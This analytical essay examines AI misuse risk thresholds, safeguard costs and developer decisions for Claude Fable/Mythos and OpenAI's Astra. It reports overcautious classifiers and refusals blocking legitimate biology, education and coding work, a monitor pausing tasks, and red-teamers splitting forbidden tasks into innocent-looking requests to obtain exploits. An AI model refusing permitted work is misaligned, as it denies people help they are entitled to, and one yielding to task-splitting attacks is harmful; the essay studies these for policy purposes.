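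Before AI reaches that level, a threshold based on novices could miss a substantial increase in risk. If a model doubled the biologists' laboratory success rate from 20% to 40% and helped nobody else, expected attacks would rise by 70%. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members fully agreed only on measuring uplift for low-skilled actors. It also reproduced Microsoft's more detailed risk levels, in which a model reaches Medium if it gives an expert with a doctorate some help with a known weapon.

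Righetti leaves out state programmes and larger groups such as Aum. Under the central estimates, the future model would add about 0.06 attacks a year across the three groups. Ten teams like those in the first example would add 0.02, so such teams could contribute substantially to the risk without accounting for most of it. No one knows how many of them exist.

The estimates for the three groups are also uncertain. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attack at 0.15% now and 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%) with the future model. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five accomplished forecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts trace part of the difficulty to biology itself, where data are uncertain, results vary between environments, and much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice.

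### Building an estimate from conditional probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks for estimates of this kind. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as how convincing a fraudulent email is, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Every node has a set of possible states with probabilities that add up to 1. If a node has arrows leading into it, those probabilities depend on the states of the nodes the arrows come from.

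The Berkeley researchers illustrate the method with phishing. Their example network links an AI model's command of language and a company's email filter, among other things, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. They don't calculate a final risk, but a smaller network shows how the arithmetic works. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in emails written by AI or by human experts, against 12% for ordinary phishing emails. If a filter lets half of all phishing emails through, then

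chance of a click = 50% × [P(convincing) × 54% + P(unconvincing) × 12%]

The chances of writing a convincing email in the first two rows are invented.

| | Novice | Skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a convincing email without AI | 10% | 80% |
| Writes a convincing email with AI | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a click without AI | 8% | 23% |
| Chance of a click with AI | 23% | 25% |
| Chance of a click with AI and a much better filter | 1.3% | 1.4% |

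Here the novice gains 15 percentage points and the skilled attacker gains two, which supports the objection that experts need a model least. Phishing differs from the four-stage attack because writing the email was the novice's only serious weakness. The better filter in the last row stops 97.25% of phishing emails, the detection rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved in the same experiment. Changing the filter node has a far larger effect than changing the attacker's skill.

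Analysts can also use a network to work backwards from an outcome to its probable cause. In the first worked example, with the model available, novices produce 0.002 expected successes a year and teams 0.03. If an attack succeeded and nobody knew who was behind it, the chance that it came from a team would be 94%. If the novices' chance of success were 50 in a million, that figure would be 38%. Investigators who later identified the attackers could use their findings to correct the estimates.

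### How good are the inputs?

The Berkeley researchers found no standard method for turning a model's test results into probabilities. Data on attacks that used AI are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate some threats to sell products. Experts often disagree about how serious a threat is.

The researchers suggest weighting each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. If an expert puts the chance of success at 30% and the estimate is weighted as 10 cases, then 4 successes in 40 real attempts bring the combined figure down to 14%. If it is weighted as 100 cases, the combined figure is 24%. The choice of weight therefore affects the answer a lot when there are few real cases, which is when expert estimates are most needed.

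Murray and colleagues applied the method on a larger scale, with nine networks for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each network multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the conditional chance of success at each stage and the damage. Scores on two sets of hacking tasks determine how much AI changes each factor.

With the AI available in autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing by amateurs. They fell for espionage by leading states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimates assumed that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from estimates with narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some extreme losses from the average. The fall is therefore weak evidence that skilled attackers gain nothing. Across all nine scenarios,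 Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between attackers' skill and the increase in risk.

The answer also depends on how capable the model is. The estimates for sabotage of large infrastructure by a highly capable group assumed that 2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated attacks, but that a model able to solve the hardest tasks in the two sets probably could. The Zero Energy results suggest that models in late 2026 are much closer to the second case, so skilled groups may now gain more than the 2025 estimates imply.

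Most of these numbers came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had the model play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large as the one based on the simulated estimates. A minority of very high values also pulled the human average above the middle half of the range. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

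Their networks also assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and that chance probably differs between groups. Suppose safeguards stop 90% of the novices in the first worked example but only 20% of the teams. Even if full access would raise the novices' chance to 50 in a million, the safeguards would increase the teams' share of the added risk from 29% to 77%.

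## What is lost when thresholds follow the worst case?

Safeguards built for the worst case have little effect on most users but greatly hinder a few, mainly biologists, security defenders and students, whose legitimate questions resemble an attacker's. This can be justified if the safeguards stop enough of the skilled attackers they were designed for. The developer of a hosted model can prevent much of the disruption by vetting users and narrowing the safeguards, but neither works once anyone can download the parameters.

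### Who pays?

Anthropic offers one model under two names. Fable 5 is for everyone and has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 is for vetted users and lacks some of them. When a classifier fires on Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, this happened at first with most requests about biology or chemistry. Anthropic also reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, but a biologist who had only Fable 5 could not get that help.

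Better classifiers can't remove this problem entirely, because some medical research is hard to tell apart from weapons work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Students and patients also lost ordinary help. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology, including educational ones and requests to interpret a lab result. Earlier Claude models could be just as strict and less consistent. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a bede.im post by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes a week in which Claude Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence) but freely discussed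 the genomes of dangerous viruses.

Security defenders have a similar problem, since they look for flaws much as attackers do. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The loss is partly one of security, because attackers using other models can still exploit the flaws that nobody repairs.

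A false alarm can also affect a defender's colleagues. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers, explains that a whole organisation can lose access because of suspicious activity if it hasn't given each user a separate identifier. The restriction lasts seven days unless OpenAI lifts it sooner on appeal.

Delays affect everyone waiting for a model. Anthropic initially decided that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its first Mythos-class model and gave it to only a handful of organisations. The public version followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

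Developers can trade delays against false alarms. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It instead released the model sooner with very broad blocks, which helped programmers and writers but hurt biologists.

When a developer withholds an open-weight model, people who need to run a model themselves lose out. A hospital, for instance, may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Users of hosted models can also lose access suddenly, which can't happen with a downloaded copy. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users for nearly three weeks. Worst-case testing doesn't always keep open-weight models from the people who need them, though, since OpenAI released gpt-oss after such tests.

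### What does "under 5% of sessions" measure?

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure counts every session in which a classifier fired, whether or not it should have. In its diagrams, Anthropic sorts requests into four kinds, and the classifiers can fire on any of them.

| Request | Does Anthropic intend to block it? | Could it be legitimate work? |
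|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Dual-use, such as much of virology | Yes | Often |
| Very likely harmless, but close to the line | Yes, as a "safety margin" | Almost always |
| Clearly harmless, but misread by the classifier | No | Yes |

When a vaccine researcher's virology question triggers a classifier, the researcher loses legitimate work even though the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. The false-alarm rate counts only blocks that Anthropic did not intend, so it is lower than the rate at which people lose legitimate work. Estimating what society loses requires the second rate, which Anthropic has not published.

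Most sessions that trigger a safeguard probably belong to people who mean no harm, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 50,000 of a million sessions trigger the safeguard and that 100 of the million involve an attacker. Even if the safeguard catches all 100, other people account for 99.8% of the triggered sessions.

Some of those people lose very little. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the safeguards overeager but notes that blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available on the same terms as before. A blocked user therefore loses the difference between the two models, which may be nothing for someone asking about symptoms but large for someone designing proteins.

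The rate in one profession can also be much higher than the 5% average. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and the classifiers fired in 90% of those, this would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate.

### How have the false alarms changed?

Anthropic has reported changes in both directions since the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
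| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cyber classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging, no rate given |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, but safeguards still likelier to trigger than Opus 5's |

The August figure applies only to biology. If biology had accounted for three of the original five percentage points, cutting those three by 85% would have lowered the overall rate to about 2.5%. Everyday health questions and lessons benefited most. Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

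The July change seems to have added little safety compared with what was lost. Anthropic made it after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. The new classifier blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker could have obtained the same help from a weaker model.

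Refusals by the model itself are much rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives refusal rates between 0% and 0.34% on harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran that test without the classifiers it uses in its products, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the whole system interrupts someone.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, so any clear difference between their scores should come from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, points out a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Cyber safeguards caused the gap by triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

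OpenAI has given no comparable rate for Astra, but it warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running tasks and work that does not appear related to security. It expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. When the monitor for misaligned behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops. Stopping a ten-hour job in its ninth hour could waste far more than refusing a question, so even a reliable count of interruptions would not show how much they wasted.

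### Are the safeguards worth it?

Whether safeguards are worth their cost can depend on which attackers the developer counts. In the invented example of 1,000 malicious novices and ten skilled teams, the model added 0.001 expected successful attacks a year from the novices and 0.02 from the teams. Suppose one successful attack costs $100 billion, safeguards halve the added risk, and the legitimate work they block costs $200 million a year.

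| Attackers counted | Yearly cost of the added risk | Value of halving it | Net result after $200 million of blocked work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and skilled teams | $2.1 billion | $1.05 billion | Gain of $850 million |
| Novices only | $100 million | $50 million | Loss of $150 million |

The choice of actor reverses the decision whenever blocked work costs between $50 million and $1.05 billion. Below that range the safeguards are worth their cost whichever actor is considered, and above it they never are. The decision also depends on the novices' chance of success. If the model raised it to 50 in a million, the other value in the earlier example, halving the novices' added risk would be worth $2.45 billion and the decision would no longer depend on the teams.

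Skilled teams can still cause harm when a threshold leaves them out. If they exist and the safeguards would stop half of their added successes, the second row omits most of the benefit. A better reason to leave them out would be that the safeguards can't stop them. Suppose the safeguards stop 90% of the novices' added successes and none of the teams'. The safeguards are then worth $90 million, less than the blocked work costs. If they also stop 20% of the teams' added successes, they are worth $490 million. They break even if they stop about 5.5% of the teams' added successes.

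The other side of the calculation needs just as much care:

cost of blocked work = sessions × share in which legitimate work is blocked × average loss per session

If the average loss is $100 in 2% of 100 million sessions a year, the annual cost is $200 million. If the weaker model's answers reduce the average loss to $20, the cost falls to $40 million, and the safeguards are worthwhile even if only novices count. A developer can therefore change the result by improving the fallback model, without making the classifiers more accurate.

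Benefits can also be concentrated in a few people. Most blocked sessions may delay someone by five minutes, while one may delay a drug by a year. Counting the rare successful attack but using the typical user's loss would understate the harm from restriction, and a calculation based on typical misuse can similarly understate the danger. Rare attacks and rare large losses are both poorly measured, so a developer should calculate a range of results and check whether the decision changes within it.

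### When every new model crosses the threshold

People learn less from a threshold as more models cross it. If a new model is equally likely to fall above or below the line, the result provides one bit of information. If 99% of new models cross, the average result provides about 0.08 bits. Thresholds based on maximal elicitation reach this point sooner, because testers who try harder get more models over the line. Treating a model as above the threshold whenever its developer can't rule that out has the same effect.

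OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. A customer who knew only that a model was treated as High would not have known which protections it had. OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, but that label could become just as uninformative if most new models reach it.

Developers can also act on a model's measured ability before it reaches the next threshold. Mythos 5.1 is still in the lower of the two cyber tiers that Anthropic uses for legal compliance, yet Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5.1 because the underlying model had done so well in tests. This makes sense when a tier covers a wide range of ability, but it makes the developer's promises less useful to outsiders, who can no longer predict the safeguards from the tier.

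A threshold that every model crosses can still bind a developer. If a company has promised certain protections above the threshold, it can't drop them just because crossing has become normal. But people would learn nothing new from hearing that a model had crossed it, so they would have to look at the scores and the resources attackers were assumed to have.

### Why might a developer avoid declaring a crossing?

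A threshold that triggers expensive requirements gives the developer a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic argued that these requirements discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed and could have given a misleading picture of the risk, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

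Developers are most tempted to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is with wording such as "significantly help". They can do this without lying, by stopping tests a little earlier, choosing a weaker scaffold or asking for one more study before they decide. If a crossing meant a three-month delay for a product that would earn $100 million a month, the developer would lose $300 million in revenue, while California's largest penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum penalty of 3% of turnover could come much closer to removing the incentive, provided regulators can detect the breach.

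The old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then relied on this escape clause, it would have had a further incentive to claim that its model added only a small marginal risk, even when that was untrue.

A developer can also rewrite a threshold. Anthropic's old policy set one at the point where a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic promised to explain in an "affirmative case" how it would keep the risk acceptable above that level. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold for automated research and dropped the promise. Such a change may reflect a better understanding of the risk or a wish to avoid what the old threshold required, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

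Anthropic responded by making it easier to admit that the risk is high. It dropped the implied promise to pause and began publishing Risk Reports, in which it can call the risk across the industry unacceptable and still go ahead. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise the company would not keep, but they also think it makes companies more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

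Developers have this incentive because crossing a threshold has serious consequences for them and they assess their own models. A stricter outside check could therefore weaken the incentive even if the consequences remained serious. An independent tester with enough access and no stake in the release date would have less reason to stop testing early. OpenAI did classify Astra as Critical despite the delay, so developers don't always act on the incentive, but one declared crossing provides no evidence about models that a developer judged to be just below the line.

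### Can a strict threshold have narrow restrictions?

When a model crosses a threshold, the required safeguards don't have to restrict every user equally. A developer can base the threshold on what a skilled team could do with the model, then apply the restrictions to particular tasks, accounts or products.

The change to Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers is an example of restricting by task. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic therefore lets everyone search source code for flaws but still blocks such searches in compiled programs. This rule blocks some harmless users who want to examine a compiled program, but it allows a lot of defensive work.

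Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Better training can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, and some of today's refusals of harmless requests may be temporary.

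A product can restrict how people use an ability instead of restricting the ability itself. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest fixes, which a person then reviews. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security without direct access to Mythos 5.1.

Skilled attackers can still try to disguise their work. In tests by the security company Trajectory Labs, red teamers split forbidden tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and they never told Fable 5.1 the overall aim. Four of the ten sessions that used this method ended with a working exploit. In all four, a weaker model supplied the decisive steps, and Anthropic expects that such models could have produced comparable results alone. Fable 5.1 therefore added little, but a team that can plan the whole attack may need the model only for pieces that look innocent.

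### Does vetting solve the problem?

Trusted access lets approved users keep an ability that the developer blocks for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, both recently expanded.

Suppose trusted access restores three-quarters of the wrongly blocked work in the invented example. The cost of the safeguards then falls from $200 million to $50 million, which equals their value if only novices count. If trusted access restored any more, the safeguards would be worth their cost whichever attackers the developer counted.

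That result assumes that the vetting stops every attacker. Halving the teams' added risk is worth $1 billion, so if 10% of the teams obtained full access, $100 million of that protection would be lost. Trusted access would do more harm than good if more than 15% of the teams got in, because the lost protection would then exceed the $150 million of restored work.

Checking credentials is not enough to keep that share low. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company blocked this work voluntarily, and no law set limits on it (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. It could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop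 bioweapons*, CNN).

These cases also show why nobody can simply count the wrongly blocked users. If Anthropic investigates a working scientist's account and still can't tell whether they meant harm, it can't label every block as right or wrong. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax attacker, would presumably have passed a check of his qualifications. A programme can review the project as well as the person and keep monitoring approved accounts, but this makes applying slower and more intrusive.

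### Who is still excluded?

Trusted access works best for people whose employer can vouch for them. A pharmaceutical company can describe its project, name the staff involved and sign an agreement. A student, an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may have an equally good reason to use the model but less evidence to support it. Fable 5 became more useful for coursework in August 2026, but a student who wants to begin a virology project still faces the dual-use block.

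Approval can also be narrow. OpenAI grants it only to a particular person or service, for a particular project, model and product. Daybreak Blue, the programme for defenders, does not include the specialist model, which requires separate approval through Daybreak Red. A consultant with several small clients may therefore need more than one approval, and those clients may be the least able to wait.

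Location also affects who gets access. After the suspension in June 2026, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations first and had to coordinate with the US government before giving more partners access. A hospital's security team in another country might have the same need but wait longer.

Excluded users can turn to open-weight models. Constantinides and Quick asked several models about a method that uses saponin, a soap-like substance, to remove human DNA from patients' samples so that microbes are easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered for five cents and, at its highest setting, scored 85% in Quick's grading, ahead of the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The test was a single question that Quick wrote himself, but it shows that blocking a request in one model doesn't always stop the work.

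If an open-weight model gives an equally good answer, the blocked biologist loses only a few minutes, as does an attacker with the same question, so the safeguard provides little protection. Restrictions on a hosted model hinder legitimate research most, and protect most against attackers, when no open-weight model can do the same work.

### Why can't this work for open weights?

Trusted access depends on accounts that the developer can check and close, but people can use a downloaded model without an account. The developer could share the parameters only with vetted laboratories, but then the model would not be open-weight, and a single leak would make the restriction useless.

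The choice is therefore starker for an open-weight release. In the invented example, a hosted model with safeguards leaves an added risk of $1.05 billion a year, and an open one without them leaves the full $2.1 billion. Publishing the parameters would be justified only if it brought at least $1.05 billion a year in extra benefits. If the estimate counted only novices, $50 million would be enough. Both figures would be lower if open-weight models of similar ability already existed.

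A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some biology documents for gpt-oss. This protection stays with the downloaded model until someone trains it on the missing material. But a vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as an attacker, and may be less willing than the attacker to pay for the training that would restore it.

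## How did these choices affect recent decisions on Claude and GPT models?

In recent decisions, the standard of proof and the kind of help that counted mattered at least as much as the assumed attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for known weapons. In 2026, it judged that three successive Mythos models fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, although it thought the first could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, and 25 days later it concluded that the model had.

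| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed actor | People with basic technical backgrounds | Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | None, because the model works without human help |
| Elicitation | Trials with people, expert red-teaming and automated tests | Mostly experts guiding a model with research tools | Automated benchmarks and expert-led tests, with fewer restrictions than the default product |
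| Main evidence | Results that left the question open | Experts' ratings and written plans | Working attacks on real software |
| Standard of proof | Treat as crossed unless ruled out | Overall judgment that the model can replace a specialist | "Cannot rule out" in August, a positive finding in September |
| Result | Stronger safeguards, crossing unconfirmed | Not crossed, but extra safeguards | Crossed, then released with safeguards |

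### Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" standard

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy linked each capability threshold to a set of protections. The set for the lower weapons threshold, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), combined classifiers and other limits on misuse with stronger security for the model's parameters. Anthropic gave the model automated tests of virology and laboratory knowledge, asked experts to probe it, and ran trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the degree of help covered by ASL-3, so it released the model with those protections.

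"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, and a developer can act on it even when a crossing is fairly unlikely. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the loss to expect if it has and nobody adds safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth adding when

p > C ÷ L

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of these safeguards, a 2% probability that the model has crossed the threshold is enough to justify them. A developer that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would leave the model without them whenever the probability was between 2% and 50%.

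The drawback is that a precautionary label can last indefinitely. Sixteen months later, Anthropic still found it difficult to determine with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold. For Mythos 5, it had reversed the burden of proof and would have classified the model as above that threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This is cautious, but the label no longer shows whether novices can make a weapon with the model's help.

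The result for Opus 4 would probably have been different if the threshold had assumed a different kind of user. Anthropic also tested the model against its next level, ASL-4, which it associated with more capable attackers, and did not apply ASL-4 protections. If the threshold had concerned ordinary users of the finished product, the model's refusals would have counted in its favour, and Anthropic would have had less reason to add protections.

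The protections also had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biology classifiers introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026, so even a very cautious standard of proof left that traffic without them for about 11 months.

### How could Mythos 5 help attackers and stay below the threshold?

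In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and could probably speed up expert teams' work on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chance of success. It also concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, which seems to conflict with the first conclusion.

Both can be true because that threshold requires the model to replace a scarce specialist. Suppose a well-funded team has a 1% chance of success alone, 3% with the model and 20% with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chance, which is significant help in the ordinary sense. But it is a poor replacement for the specialist because it adds only 2 of the 19 percentage points that the specialist would.

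The threshold also covers the whole project, from designing the agent to testing and releasing it. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. But the model could match experts at several stages without crossing the threshold if a team still had to recruit a specialist for another essential stage.

This reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't make the model safe. In the example, two more attempts in every hundred succeed, whether or not the model has replaced anyone. Anthropic acknowledged this by calling the catastrophic risk from novel weapons low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. It responded with the biology classifiers on Fable 5 and the vetted access to Mythos 5 described earlier.

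Those measures resemble what Anthropic had planned for a model above the threshold. In its policy, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses at that point, and the new classifiers did roughly that. The policy also calls for identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and advising policymakers on how to detect them.

Declaring a crossing would have mattered more for security. Above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not do much harm with a stolen model. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing its parameters, though it did not think states were prioritising such attempts. If it had declared a crossing, the gap between this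 assessment and its recommendation would have been much harder to overlook.

### Did the new wording decide the result?

Anthropic's revised threshold took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the company released Mythos 5. The February version required a model to provide only significant help, but with weapons far more harmful than COVID-19. By Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 comes close to providing significant help. It is less clear whether that help extends to weapons that harmful, because Anthropic judged the model against the new threshold.

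Anthropic described the revision as a clarification, not a change of substance, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents. That is hard to accept in full, because a model can help a team a lot without replacing its specialist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August assessment, Mowshowitz considers specialist replacement a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new wording excludes other routes to a weapon.

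The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to fit the model. The company could have had early test results by late May, but it lowered the amount of harm required, which makes the threshold easier to cross. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to add protections if a model looks dangerous but technically falls short. Anthropic did the latter with Mythos 5. When companies make such changes, nobody can tell in advance which results will lead to which protections.

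The kind of help required probably affected the outcome more than the choice of actor. If the threshold had been "significantly increases the chance of success" for the same well-resourced team, Mythos 5 would have crossed it by Anthropic's account. The replacement test would make little sense for a team of the world's best weapons scientists, since they would have no missing specialist to replace. Fable 5 would have fallen even further short if the test had considered its ordinary users.

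### What did the expert red-teamers find?

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a dangerous scenario with a model and then judge how much it helped. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used its own panel and one from Deloitte, and gave participants an earlier helpful-only version with web search and research tools. This is closer to adversary-matched elicitation for a well-funded team than testing a novice with a chat window would be.

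The experts found that Mythos 5 was fast and had very broad knowledge. Two biologists rated it as comparable to or better than a knowledgeable specialist, and several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. Chemistry experts rated its help at or near a specialist's level, somewhat higher than the typical rating in biology.

They also found serious weaknesses. The model preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it presented optimistic plans that it withdrew when challenged. It sometimes noticed a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. It was good at combining published ideas but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new, which matters a great deal for a threshold about novel weapons.

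Expert ratings are an indirect measure of whether a model can replace an expert. A virologist who already knows most of what the model provides may rate its help as modest, even if a general biologist would find the same answers invaluable. But the virologist can also correct errors that the general biologist would miss, so the finished plan may be better than one the general biologist could produce with the model. The exercises described earlier, in which generalists with Mythos 5 mostly outperformed specialists, are therefore a more direct test of replacement, although they included only six pairs.

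The red-teamers also graded the feasibility of their own scenarios, mostly favourably. Nobody could check these grades by building the weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not test the model's biological designs in practice.

### How did Anthropic weigh the evidence?

Anthropic named three main pieces of evidence that the threshold had been crossed: the generalists' success, the experts' reports, and a computer test on the protein shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. In the computer test, models had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 did best overall and stayed accurate when testers supplied potentially misleading training data, which had made earlier models' predictions worse.

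In a related test, models analysed RNA sequences and designed new ones. Mythos 5's average design score was higher than those of 75% of the 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic considers tests like these necessary but insufficient, since designing a sequence is only one part of making a weapon.

The most important counterevidence was the model's weak ideas and poor strategic judgment. Anthropic also discounted the strong results for two broader reasons. In its experience, AI does worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and only skilled users get a model's best scientific performance.

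The point about elicitation is a weak reason to place Mythos 5 below this threshold. It would apply strongly to a student, but the assumed team has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, so it could hire someone skilled at prompting and work with the model for a year. The test is supposed to be about a capable adversary, so a typical user's difficulties should not count towards placing the model below the threshold. The gap between tests and real work is a better reason, because it could affect any team.

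### What changed with Mythos 5.1?

In September, Anthropic reached the same result for Mythos 5.1, which it considered modestly more capable. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

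Anthropic also asked scientists and engineers from its fellowship programme to design a harmful agent with the model's help. The model contributed substantially, but the plans were only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory protocols and practical arrangements. The fellows found that they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions. This is evidence against the model being able to replace a specialist, though a well-resourced team would also have such knowledge.

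Red-teaming revealed two further weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found, which a reader would need to know the field to notice. It also misjudged how specific its plans had to be and ignored constraints such as limited laboratory space. Better prompts and software reduced these problems somewhat, but even sustained effort did not fix the model's lack of new ideas.

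The red-teamers saw these weaknesses in a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects they were more pronounced there than in the final model. Testers remove refusals to see more of a model's ability, but this version may have shown less of it. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly reduced confidence.

### Mythos 5.2 and the missing trigger

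Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again judged it below the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

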